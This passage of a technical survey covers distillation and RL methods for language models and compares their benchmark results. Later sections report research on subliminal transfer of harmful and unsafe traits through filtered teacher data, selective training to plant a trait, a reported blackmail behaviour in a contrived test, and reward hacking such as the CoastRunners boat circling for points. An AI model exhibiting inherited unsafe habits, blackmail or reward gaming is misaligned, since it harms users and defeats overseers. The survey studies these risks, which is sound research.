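| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.3% | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |

Training took only slightly longer, 4.48 hours instead of 4.38, because the method reuses scores that the program has already computed. But the method requires problems with checkable answers.

The method discarded 49% of the answers in the Qwen3-8B experiment and 68% in the DeepSeek one. Only 6% and 8% of the answers had a positive total, so wrong answers with positive totals can explain only a small part of the discards. Nearly nine-tenths of the discarded answers must have been right answers with negative totals. This is partly to be expected, because the average reward is negative whenever the two models differ at all. The method may work largely by having the student learn from its wrong answers and discarding most of its right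 ones.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) found independent support for this in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*. The teacher's signal agreed with an estimate of the ideal update much better on wrong answers than on right ones, where the signal was noisy. The discarded answers still have some value. A student that Gan and colleagues trained only on the conflicting answers reached 43.4%, far above its starting point and just below ordinary distillation. In the example with 7 × 8, the wrong answer has a positive total, but the token "54" still gets its penalty.

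The reward-aligned method's gains may not carry over to other models. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the method with a different teacher and with students that had already gone through SFT. It did worse than ordinary on-policy distillation in five of six comparisons on mathematics. A team considering the method could run ordinary distillation as well to compare the results.

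### Extreme penalties and missing skills

Penalties have no fixed limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the reward is −8.5, almost eight times the magnitude of the +1.1 in the first example. A few such tokens can dominate an update, and they occur where the text is least like the teacher's training data.

Xing and colleagues limit the damage by accepting each token's reward with probability $\min(T/S, 1)$, where $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give the token. The reward for the token with a teacher probability of 0.05 and a student probability of 0.5 is accepted 10% of the time, while the reward for the token with 0.6 and 0.2 is always accepted. When they reject a reward, they instead train the student by forward KL towards the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at that position, so the student learns what to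 write there and not only what to avoid.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 46.8% accuracy on three mathematics competitions. Ignoring the extreme tokens gave 47.7%, and replacing their rewards with forward KL gave 49.0%. Using the same 64-token forward KL at every position gave only 1.4%. In a broader test of mathematics, science, programming and instruction following with another student, the full method raised the average from 48.3% to 51.7%.

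*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* similarly reduces the dependence on single tokens. At each position, it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens, not just for the token the student chose.

Another limitation is that the teacher can score only what the student writes. Suppose a useful step has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the point where the student needs it. In 4,000 answers, the student has only a 33% chance of writing it at least once, so the teacher can seldom reward it. This is why the Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab begin with SFT, which can make new kinds of text probable enough for the student to produce. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also handle images.

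Xing and colleagues deal with skills the student lacks by having the teacher write the opening of each answer. The openings get shorter during training until the student writes the whole answer itself. Adding them raised the average mathematics score from 49.0% to 49.9%. Shenfeld and colleagues met the same limitation when they found that their method could not easily turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

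### Teachers that have seen the answer

In self-distillation with a worked solution, the teacher sees a solution that the student doesn't have. A teacher that has the answer has little need to check its steps or consider another approach, so it may penalise these habits even though the student needs them. Similarly, an expert who goes straight to the right door never shows a learner how to look for it.

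*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics and programming with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A teacher that saw the full solution raised average accuracy over five models by 0.9 points when training was limited to the first 256 tokens of each answer, but lowered it by 1.0 point when the limit was 1,024 tokens. The models' answers grew more than 12% longer in both cases.

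The correctness of the information mattered surprisingly little. In one test the teacher saw only a final answer, which was sometimes wrong on purpose:

| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Correct answer | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, by a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Wrong answer, at random | 40.8% | 56.9% |

The small model improved and the larger one got worse whether or not the answers were correct. The main cause must therefore have been something other than the answers' content, such as the way any extra text in the prompt changes the teacher's style.

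The worst result came from a 4-billion-parameter model fresh from SFT. Self-distillation lowered its accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0%. Its answers more than doubled in length, and only 3% of them still had the required format. Growing length and broken formatting are easy to monitor, and either is a good reason to stop a run.

The method is attractive because it takes little compute. On mathematics, Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 38.0% after 0.66 GPU hours, while RL with GRPO took 114 hours to bring the same model to 37.1%. But the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended below their starting accuracy.

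These results seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' success, especially since Olmo-3-7B-Think gained 12.5 points on medical questions in one study and lost accuracy on mathematics in the other. The most likely explanation is that the medical demonstrations contained knowledge the model lacked, whereas the model could already solve most of the mathematics problems and relied on its habit of checking to do so. Shenfeld and colleagues also updated the teacher along with the student, while Li and colleagues kept it fixed.

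Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, try to isolate the effect of giving the teacher written feedback on the student's answer. They compare the teacher's probabilities with and without the feedback, and train the student only on the change. They measure a rise as a share of the largest possible rise, so a rise from 40% to 60% counts as a third and a rise from 1% to 2% as about a hundredth. A log-ratio would rank the second rise higher, because the probability doubled. They also train the student on some answers that the teacher writes, because advice about a step becomes useless once the student has taken another path. The method beat ordinary feedback-based distillation on tests of knowledge and tool use.

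### Whether the teacher has to be right

A teacher that fails a problem can still give useful scores on it. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares a teacher that had extra RL training with one trained by the same recipe as the student. Distillation from the RL-trained teacher worked even on problems that teacher never solved, while distillation from the other teacher failed even on problems it always solved. The paper argues that the student learns where in an answer to be certain and where to keep several options open. This is consistent with *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that a good teacher needs abilities the student lacks and a compatible way of reasoning.

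Ai and colleagues make use of this by adjusting the weight of problems that the teacher failed instead of dropping them. They first train a copy of the student only on problems the teacher solved. If that training makes the student's answer to one of the other problems more likely, that answer gets more weight. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.4% to 69.1%.

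They also collected the student's answers and the teacher's scores once, before training, and reused them throughout. This took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 36 to 48 for methods that collect new answers during training. Even without the weights, training on the reused answers gave 66.4%, slightly more than the 65.4% from ordinary on-policy distillation. Collecting new answers during training may therefore matter less than the name "on-policy" implies, at least when the student starts from a good SFT model and changes only a little.

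Sometimes the student stops improving while it is still far from matching its teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) found this across several models and tasks, and traced it to a learning signal that fades early while much of the loss remains. A loss that levels off well above zero therefore doesn't show that the student has learned all it can. Comparing the student's accuracy with the teacher's on the same held-out problems shows how much is left to gain.

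## Adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning

A teacher that scores every token has to process the student's answers throughout training. If a program can check final answers, an engineer can instead collect the teacher's solutions once and mix them with the student's attempts during RL.

### Rewards relative to a group

Most of these methods build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one.

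For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the student wrote the answer. It normally clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in a successful answer started at 10% probability, the incentive to raise it stops at 12% until the student writes new answers.

The student learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. LUFFY, the April 2025 method from Yan and colleagues, therefore replaces one attempt in each group of eight with a correct solution from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If the student's seven attempts all fail, the teacher's solution gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO's formula and each failure gets −0.38. If six of the seven succeed, each correct solution, including the teacher's, gets only +0.38, so the teacher's influence decreases as the student improves.

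LUFFY itself leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which gives smaller numbers:

| Student's own attempts that succeed | GRPO: success / failure | LUFFY: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 3 of 7 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.500 / −0.500 |
| 6 of 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

The teacher's solution has less influence as the student succeeds more often, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this decline steeper. With the division, the teacher's advantage is 2.65 times as large when the student always fails as when the group is evenly split between correct and incorrect solutions. Without it, the ratio is 1.75.

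### Making unlikely tokens count

GRPO's ratio divides the student's probability for each token by the probability that the model that wrote the text gave it. For a teacher's solution, the second probability is often unavailable, and the teacher may split text into tokens differently. Yan and colleagues set it to 1, so the ratio becomes the student's probability for the token. A token to which the student gives a 1% probability then has a hundredth of the weight it would have in SFT, although it may be what the student needs to learn. In their experiments, training with this ratio mostly reinforced the parts of the teacher's solution to which the student already gave high probability, and the student's answers quickly became less varied.

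Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio $x$ with $x/(x+0.1)$, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens. The weight on a token with probability $\pi$ becomes $0.1\,\pi/(\pi+0.1)^2$:

| Student's probability for the teacher's token | Weight in SFT | Weight without shaping | Weight with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
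| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Yan and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging scores over six mathematics benchmarks. RL alone reached 45.5%. Adding the teacher's solution without shaping lowered the average to 44.4%. Shaping raised it to 47.8%, and removing the clipping on the student's own tokens raised it further to 50.1%.

"Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance" also compared LUFFY with other ways of using the same teacher. SFT alone reached 44.1%, SFT followed by RL 48.2%, and RL with an added SFT loss 40.1%. LUFFY appeared to perform better than all three, and it took 616 GPU hours, compared with 1,040 for SFT followed by RL.

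### The faulty baseline

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of LUFFY's apparent advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baseline.

Training software often splits a batch into pieces that fit in memory and adds up their gradients. In DeepSpeed, a widely used library, a bug let only the first piece's gradients reach the optimizer when the optimizer ran on the CPU, so with eight equal pieces, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect. A second bug averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the pieces, so a token in a 1,000-token piece counted eight times as much as one in an 8,000-token piece. On a set of six benchmarks, fixing the first bug alone raised SFT's score from 48.3% to 53.4%, fixing the second alone raised it to 49.1%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%.

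LUFFY's training did not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug affected only its competitor. The table uses the original six mathematics benchmarks, plus three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| SFT then RL, original figures | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY, original figures | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| LUFFY, rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3% | 58.0% |
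| SFT, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0% | 59.9% |

Corrected SFT beat LUFFY on mathematics even without RL. SRFT, the best of the five mixed methods compared, had a reported score of 53.2% on mathematics, though its 62.5% on other subjects is still the highest. SFT followed by 50 RL steps instead of 500 reached 55.6% on mathematics with 55% of LUFFY's computation.

The difference was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method and 14.4% for LUFFY. After SFT, the Llama model earned about 60% of the available reward when RL began, while LUFFY never got above 30%. Yan and colleagues were right that a teacher's solutions can help a model learn when RL alone fails, but SFT was a much better way to supply them here.

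The correction covers two models and one subject. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once, but their pipeline still beats LUFFY's original score by 6.9 points. They also did not test whether mixing in teacher solutions helps a model that has already had good SFT.

### Openings that shrink

LUFFY shows the student complete solutions throughout training. A natural alternative is to give it only the opening and let it finish. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, an October 2026 paper, do this as follows:

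1. Give the student the teacher's full reasoning for the first 50 training steps, then shorten it gradually to 10% along a cosine curve. Halfway through the decline, the student gets 55%.
2. Let the student finish the solution, and check the answer.
3. If the answer is right, add the combined solution to the group. If it is wrong, add the teacher's full solution instead.
4. Treat the student's part of the combined solution as off-policy too.

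Step 4 is needed because the opening puts the student in situations it would rarely reach alone. When the student continued from the opening, it gave its own tokens lower probabilities than it did in its unaided attempts. MOER limits the weight of any teacher token to which the student assigns a probability below 10%, and it keeps the clipping that LUFFY removed.

With the same model and training problems, MOER averaged 49.1% on mathematics and 59.0% on other subjects, compared with 48.4% and 57.3% in a new run of LUFFY. Without step 3, MOER's mathematics score was 46.2%. On a programming benchmark, a different 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% with MOER and 33.8% with LUFFY, and its answers with MOER were about a third as long.

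Zhong and colleagues list SFT followed by RL at 48.2%. Their figures for it match those in the LUFFY paper on every benchmark, so they predate the correction. MOER is 7.9 points below the corrected result. MOER may well be the more stable of the two mixed methods, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer it to SFT followed by RL.

### Only when every attempt fails

A teacher's solution matters most when the student has no success of its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, a January 2026 paper, use it only then. Their student operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Their expert, Agent S2, is a system of separate planning and execution modules, some of whose actions the student cannot perform. The method, BEPA, therefore begins by translating the expert's runs:

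1. Have a language model summarise each successful expert run as a plan, and let the student carry out the plan itself. This worked for 88 of 115 runs.
2. Store one successful run per task.
3. During RL, let the student make eight attempts without the plan. If all fail, replace one with the stored run. If any succeed, store one of the new successes instead.

The OSWorld-Verified benchmark has 369 tasks, of which the researchers used 128 for training.

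| Method | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| RL alone | 58.0% | 5.3% | 23.6% |
| SFT then RL | 39.4% | 1.7% | 14.7% |
| LUFFY | 65.4% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| Replacement after failure, with the expert's own runs | 66.5% | 1.3% | 23.9% |
| BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% | 32.1% |

Most of BEPA's gain came on the training tasks. On the 241 held-out tasks, it raised the number solved from about 14 to 25. Waiting for failure was not enough by itself, since the method in the fifth row also waits for failure and generalised worst. The main benefit came from turning the expert's solutions into runs that the student could have produced.

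SFT followed by RL did very badly here, although it was the best method in mathematics, probably partly because this student had less data. It had about 1,000 recorded steps, from an expert that works quite differently, while the students in mathematics learned from about 46,000 solutions. The screen also changes between attempts, with pop-ups and advertisements that a memorised sequence of clicks cannot handle. The experiment predates the discovery of the SFT bugs, so it would be worth checking whether they affected this baseline too.

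### Hints during training only

A hint influences the student's attempt without supplying any of its text. In Ji, Wang and colleagues' *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (May 2026), the hint is a list of actions that solve the task, such as searches and page visits, without any reasoning. If every unaided attempt fails, the program uses binary search to look for the shortest hint that leads to at least one success. For a list of 16 actions, this takes about four or five extra groups of attempts instead of 16.

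The student will have no hints after training, so the update has to strengthen what it would do without them. The method divides each token's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint. If a useful search has a probability of 80% with the hint and 10% without it, the ratio starts at 0.125. Longer hints make these ratios vary more and the updates less reliable, so the method looks for the shortest hint.

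The table shows accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model on four tests of web research, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 25.2% | 12.1% | 18.0% | 15.3% | 81.3% |
| RL with hints | 35.9% | 39.9% | 37.0% | 20.4% | 83.0% |
| SFT then RL | 36.9% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 26.3% | 76.3% |
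| SFT, then RL with hints | 40.8% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 28.0% | 77.4% |

Hints performed about as well as SFT followed by RL, without the drop in instruction following. The last row also bears on the question Limozin and colleagues left open. In this setting, expert help improved RL even after SFT, by 2 to 8 points on the research tests, although the researchers did not try to build the best possible SFT stage.

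When the agent received hints whether or not it had failed, its GAIA score fell to 24.3%, slightly below RL alone. Adding 10% irrelevant actions to the hints made little difference, but adding 20% lowered the GAIA score to 29.1%.

*RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) inserts single expert steps instead. In some attempts, each step after the first has a 50% chance of coming from a recorded expert run with a similar history, and the student continues from there. It reports an average gain of 5.0% across fourteen datasets.

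### Reading the training curves

Training can become unstable when the teacher's text is too unlikely under the student. An engineer can measure how unlikely the text is before training. In the desktop experiment, 58% of the tokens in the expert's raw runs had a probability below 20% under the student. That share fell to 32% after conversion to the student's format and to 11% after the student had carried out the plans itself. It was 27% for the student's unaided attempts. During training, instability shows as a sudden rise in answer length and in the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities. TRAPO, a method that could fill half of each group with expert-guided answers, collapsed this way in Zhong and colleagues' tests and finished at 2.0% on mathematics.

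The student's own tokens can cause the same problem if clipping is removed. If a token's probability was 1% when the student wrote it and is 5% a few updates later, its ratio is 5. When Zhong and colleagues made four updates per batch of answers, LUFFY's entropy rose sharply and its accuracy fell, while MOER remained stable.

When exploration is lost, entropy instead falls towards zero. Yan and colleagues saw this within about 200 steps of RL alone, and even sooner when they added teacher solutions without shaping. In the desktop experiment, entropy collapsed during SFT and was hard to restore in the later RL. To avoid a collapse, MOER needed its upper clipping limit raised from 1.2 to 1.24.

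The student can complete a correct opening and still get the wrong answer, so it helps to track the accuracy of its completions separately from that of its unaided attempts. When Zhong and colleagues stopped replacing wrong completions, completion accuracy fell to zero and entropy rose sharply. In a healthy run, completions start out more accurate than unaided attempts, and the gap closes gradually. If the gap is still wide when the openings have become short, the student probably still depends on the teacher.

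A student that copies the teacher's surface form writes longer answers without getting more of them right. When Yan and colleagues added an SFT loss to RL, their student soon wrote longer answers than the teacher. They measured how much the student's wording overlapped with the teacher's solutions on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 57.5 for SFT, 44.8 for LUFFY and 8.8 for RL alone, though the faulty software may have distorted the figure for SFT. Long answers at the start of RL are not a problem in themselves. After corrected SFT, answers averaged about 5,000 tokens, then shortened to 3,700 during RL as the reward rose.

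Another sign of copying is that the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's solutions but not its own successful attempts. Wang and colleagues saw this after SFT and, to a lesser extent, with LUFFY. With BEPA, both kinds of solution became more likely.

### Choosing the model to start from

If SFT comes first, the engineer usually has several fine-tuned models and the resources to run RL on only one or two. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the most accurate model can be a mistake, after training hundreds of models with more than a million GPU hours. More passes over the same examples kept raising accuracy after SFT, even when they lowered accuracy after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick gains in SFT but a worse final result than training on a random selection.

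Accuracy after SFT still had some predictive value. The table shows rank correlations with accuracy after RL, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Pass@64 after SFT | Loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
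| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

Pass@64 was a better guide than ordinary accuracy in every case. GRPO can learn from a problem only if some attempts succeed, and pass@64 gives more credit for problems the model rarely solves. A problem with 4 correct answers out of 256 scores 1.6% on ordinary accuracy but 69% on pass@64.

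Held-out loss was nearly as good when the models had learned from the same kind of data. With more passes over the data, the loss eventually rose even while accuracy was still improving, and models with higher loss gained less from RL. Held-out loss is not comparable across models trained on different selections of examples, because each selection has its own held-out set.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (November 2026) found no significant correlation between results after SFT and results after GRPO. That doesn't rule out a moderate correlation, and many of its models were trained on deliberately flawed data, so the result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' figures. Every form of SFT in the paper, when followed by GRPO, still beat GRPO alone. Even eight corrupted examples that taught only the form of an answer raised the final score to 69.3%. This advantage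 does not hold for every model. Kang and colleagues' Qwen3 model scored much higher after SFT than before it, but extra passes over the data made its result after RL worse.

In Limozin and colleagues' correction, better SFT did lead to better RL, because the bugs had left the model undertrained. A higher SFT score is therefore more trustworthy when it comes from fixing a fault than from repeating data or choosing easier examples. Kang and colleagues recommend first discarding any model with both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Their RL runs took up to five days each, so it is worth sampling a few hundred answers per test problem to rank the models first.

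## What a learner takes over besides the skill

A student can take over its teacher's tone, preferences and bad habits along with the skill. Engineers usually judge a student by its accuracy or return, which won't reveal these traits. Some of them aren't visible in the training data either.

### Style without accuracy

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and concluded that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

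On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, the best copy gave an overview and a list of differences, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout. Raters who lacked the expertise or time to check could easily miss such errors.

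More data of the same kind didn't help, but a larger base model and a narrower goal did. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models only on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 factual questions, accuracy on similar questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's own.

Later distillation has mostly followed this narrower approach, with better teachers and base models. Teachers now write out their reasoning, so the data include the steps to an answer as well as its phrasing. Students can gain real skill this way, as they did on Kajitsuka and colleagues' reasoning puzzles, but engineers should still measure accuracy separately in every subject that matters.

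Copying an expert's procedure doesn't guarantee the expert's result. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a programming agent with the Claude model whose recorded work it learned from. The student used the teacher's full range of actions. But its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so how closely it resembled the teacher was barely related to whether it solved the task.

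### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can acquire a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Tell a model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have this teacher continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
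2. Discard every reply that contains anything but numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the original study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training, and about 60% of the time after training on number sequences generated by a teacher model prompted to favor owls.

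A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on $a + b$, while its preference for owls depends on $b$ alone. Teacher and student both start with $a = b = 0$, and then someone raises the teacher's $b$ to 1. To match the teacher's numbers, the student needs a sum of 1. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally, because they affect the sum equally, and stops at $a = b = 0.5$. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. If a different model's numbers depended on $a + c$, the same training would leave its $b$ unchanged.

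Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting point, training the student for a small step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar process inside real language models. The prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students hardly acquired the trait. They also added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to the original model. This had no effect for four of the animals, and students also failed to learn those four.

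### Does the starting model have to be the same?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of small open models.

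| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these shares is well above chance. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student had become worse at language in general, so ordinary distillation may produce different gains.

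On-policy distillation depended less on the teacher and student sharing a model. In one set of experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the pairs, the student gained more of the preference from the different model than from a biased copy of itself. The teacher in these experiments scored every possible next token, including animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between two different sizes of Pythia.

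### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too unstable to be a dependable channel. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Their original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. One student model did so 50.4% of the time when tested with its training system prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

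Lawrence Feng's reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), shows that training all the weights also transfers the trait if the learning rate is right and there are far more examples, up to a million. In one run, the probability the student gave to "cat" rose throughout the first thousand training steps, but the student almost never named cats because the usual sampling settings never pick very unlikely tokens. The effect is fragile in small experiments, but a null result from one prompt and a few hundred sampled answers is weak evidence that a student has not picked up the trait.

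### Harmful traits

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way as a harmless liking for owls. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport. They then used these teachers to train students on ordinary prompts or on mathematics problems. A separate model removed any harmful answers to the ordinary prompts before the students learned from them. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 6.7% of test questions, compared with an average of 83.3% for the teachers. The table shows the students' rates.

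| Training method | Ordinary prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Some of the ordinary prompts asked for advice, so the filter may have let through slightly poor judgement that a student could learn from in the usual way. This is unlikely to explain the results with mathematics. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote all the text itself, and in a test with another model, removing the student's harmful answers before each update made no difference.

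*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the same problem in agents that use tools. The students learned an unsafe habit from recordings that the researchers had cleaned. The actions left in those recordings were less consequential than an ordinary agent's, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious. The researchers could not find what in the recordings passed on the habit.

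Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a 2026 research update, describes "hereditary traits" in a version of the commercial model Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These traits include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the training examples that show a trait often does surprisingly little to reduce it.

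A learner can also acquire a trait without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to predict uniformly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards a chosen favourite animal and left some of the others out of the loss. This selection alone changed which animal the model named, so whoever selects the training data can also introduce a trait.

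### Copies of copies

When one model's output trains the next, errors can build up over generations. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, generated a new dataset with it, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less and less accurately and eventually produced repetitive nonsense.

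When each model learns from the one before, rare behaviour disappears first. Suppose 1% of human drivers stop for a person waiting at the kerb. The first model learns from 100 human drives, and each later model learns from 100 drives by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the human drives include no such stop, in which case neither the first model nor any later one will stop.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this setup is unrealistic, because it throws away the old data each time. They compare replacing the data with accumulating it. For linear regression, let $E$ be the expected error from fitting one batch of real data. After $n$ generations,

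$$\text{replacing: } nE \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E$$

If each generation's data replace the previous data, the new random error adds in full to the earlier errors. If the data accumulate, the $n$th batch makes up only $1/n$ of the total, so it shifts the model by $1/n$ of its error. Squaring that shift gives the $1/n^2$ in the formula. After ten generations, the error is $10E$ if the data are replaced and $1.55E$ if they accumulate. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language and image models. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data in each generation. A team that repeatedly distils its own models should therefore keep the original demonstrations in the mixture.

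### Flaws in the learner's own reward

A learner trained on a reward instead of an expert's demonstrations doesn't pick up the expert's habits, but it will exploit any mistake in the reward. Under the simple reward for staying on the road, a van that parks there and never moves collects all 1,500 points, so RL would not favor driving over parking.

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet scored about 20% more than human players.

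Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large network in place of human judgement and trained a smaller one to predict its ratings. They then selected or trained answers to score well with the smaller network. At first the larger network's ratings improved too, but with more optimisation they fell while the smaller network's kept rising. When the method was simply to write several answers and keep the highest rated, the true score changed by roughly

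$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the smaller network. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. This is one reason for the penalties that keep a policy near its cloned starting point during RL.

### The case for imitation

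An agent cloned from human racers would have tried to finish the boat race, because none of them circled in the lagoon. More generally, a good imitator mostly does what people have been seen doing, so its behaviour is easier to anticipate. However, an agent trained by ordinary cloning can drift into situations that no recording covers.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a cautious imitator that asks for help instead. It keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator, and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

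1. Take all the candidates that are still plausible, down to a very low threshold.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it.
3. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator act.

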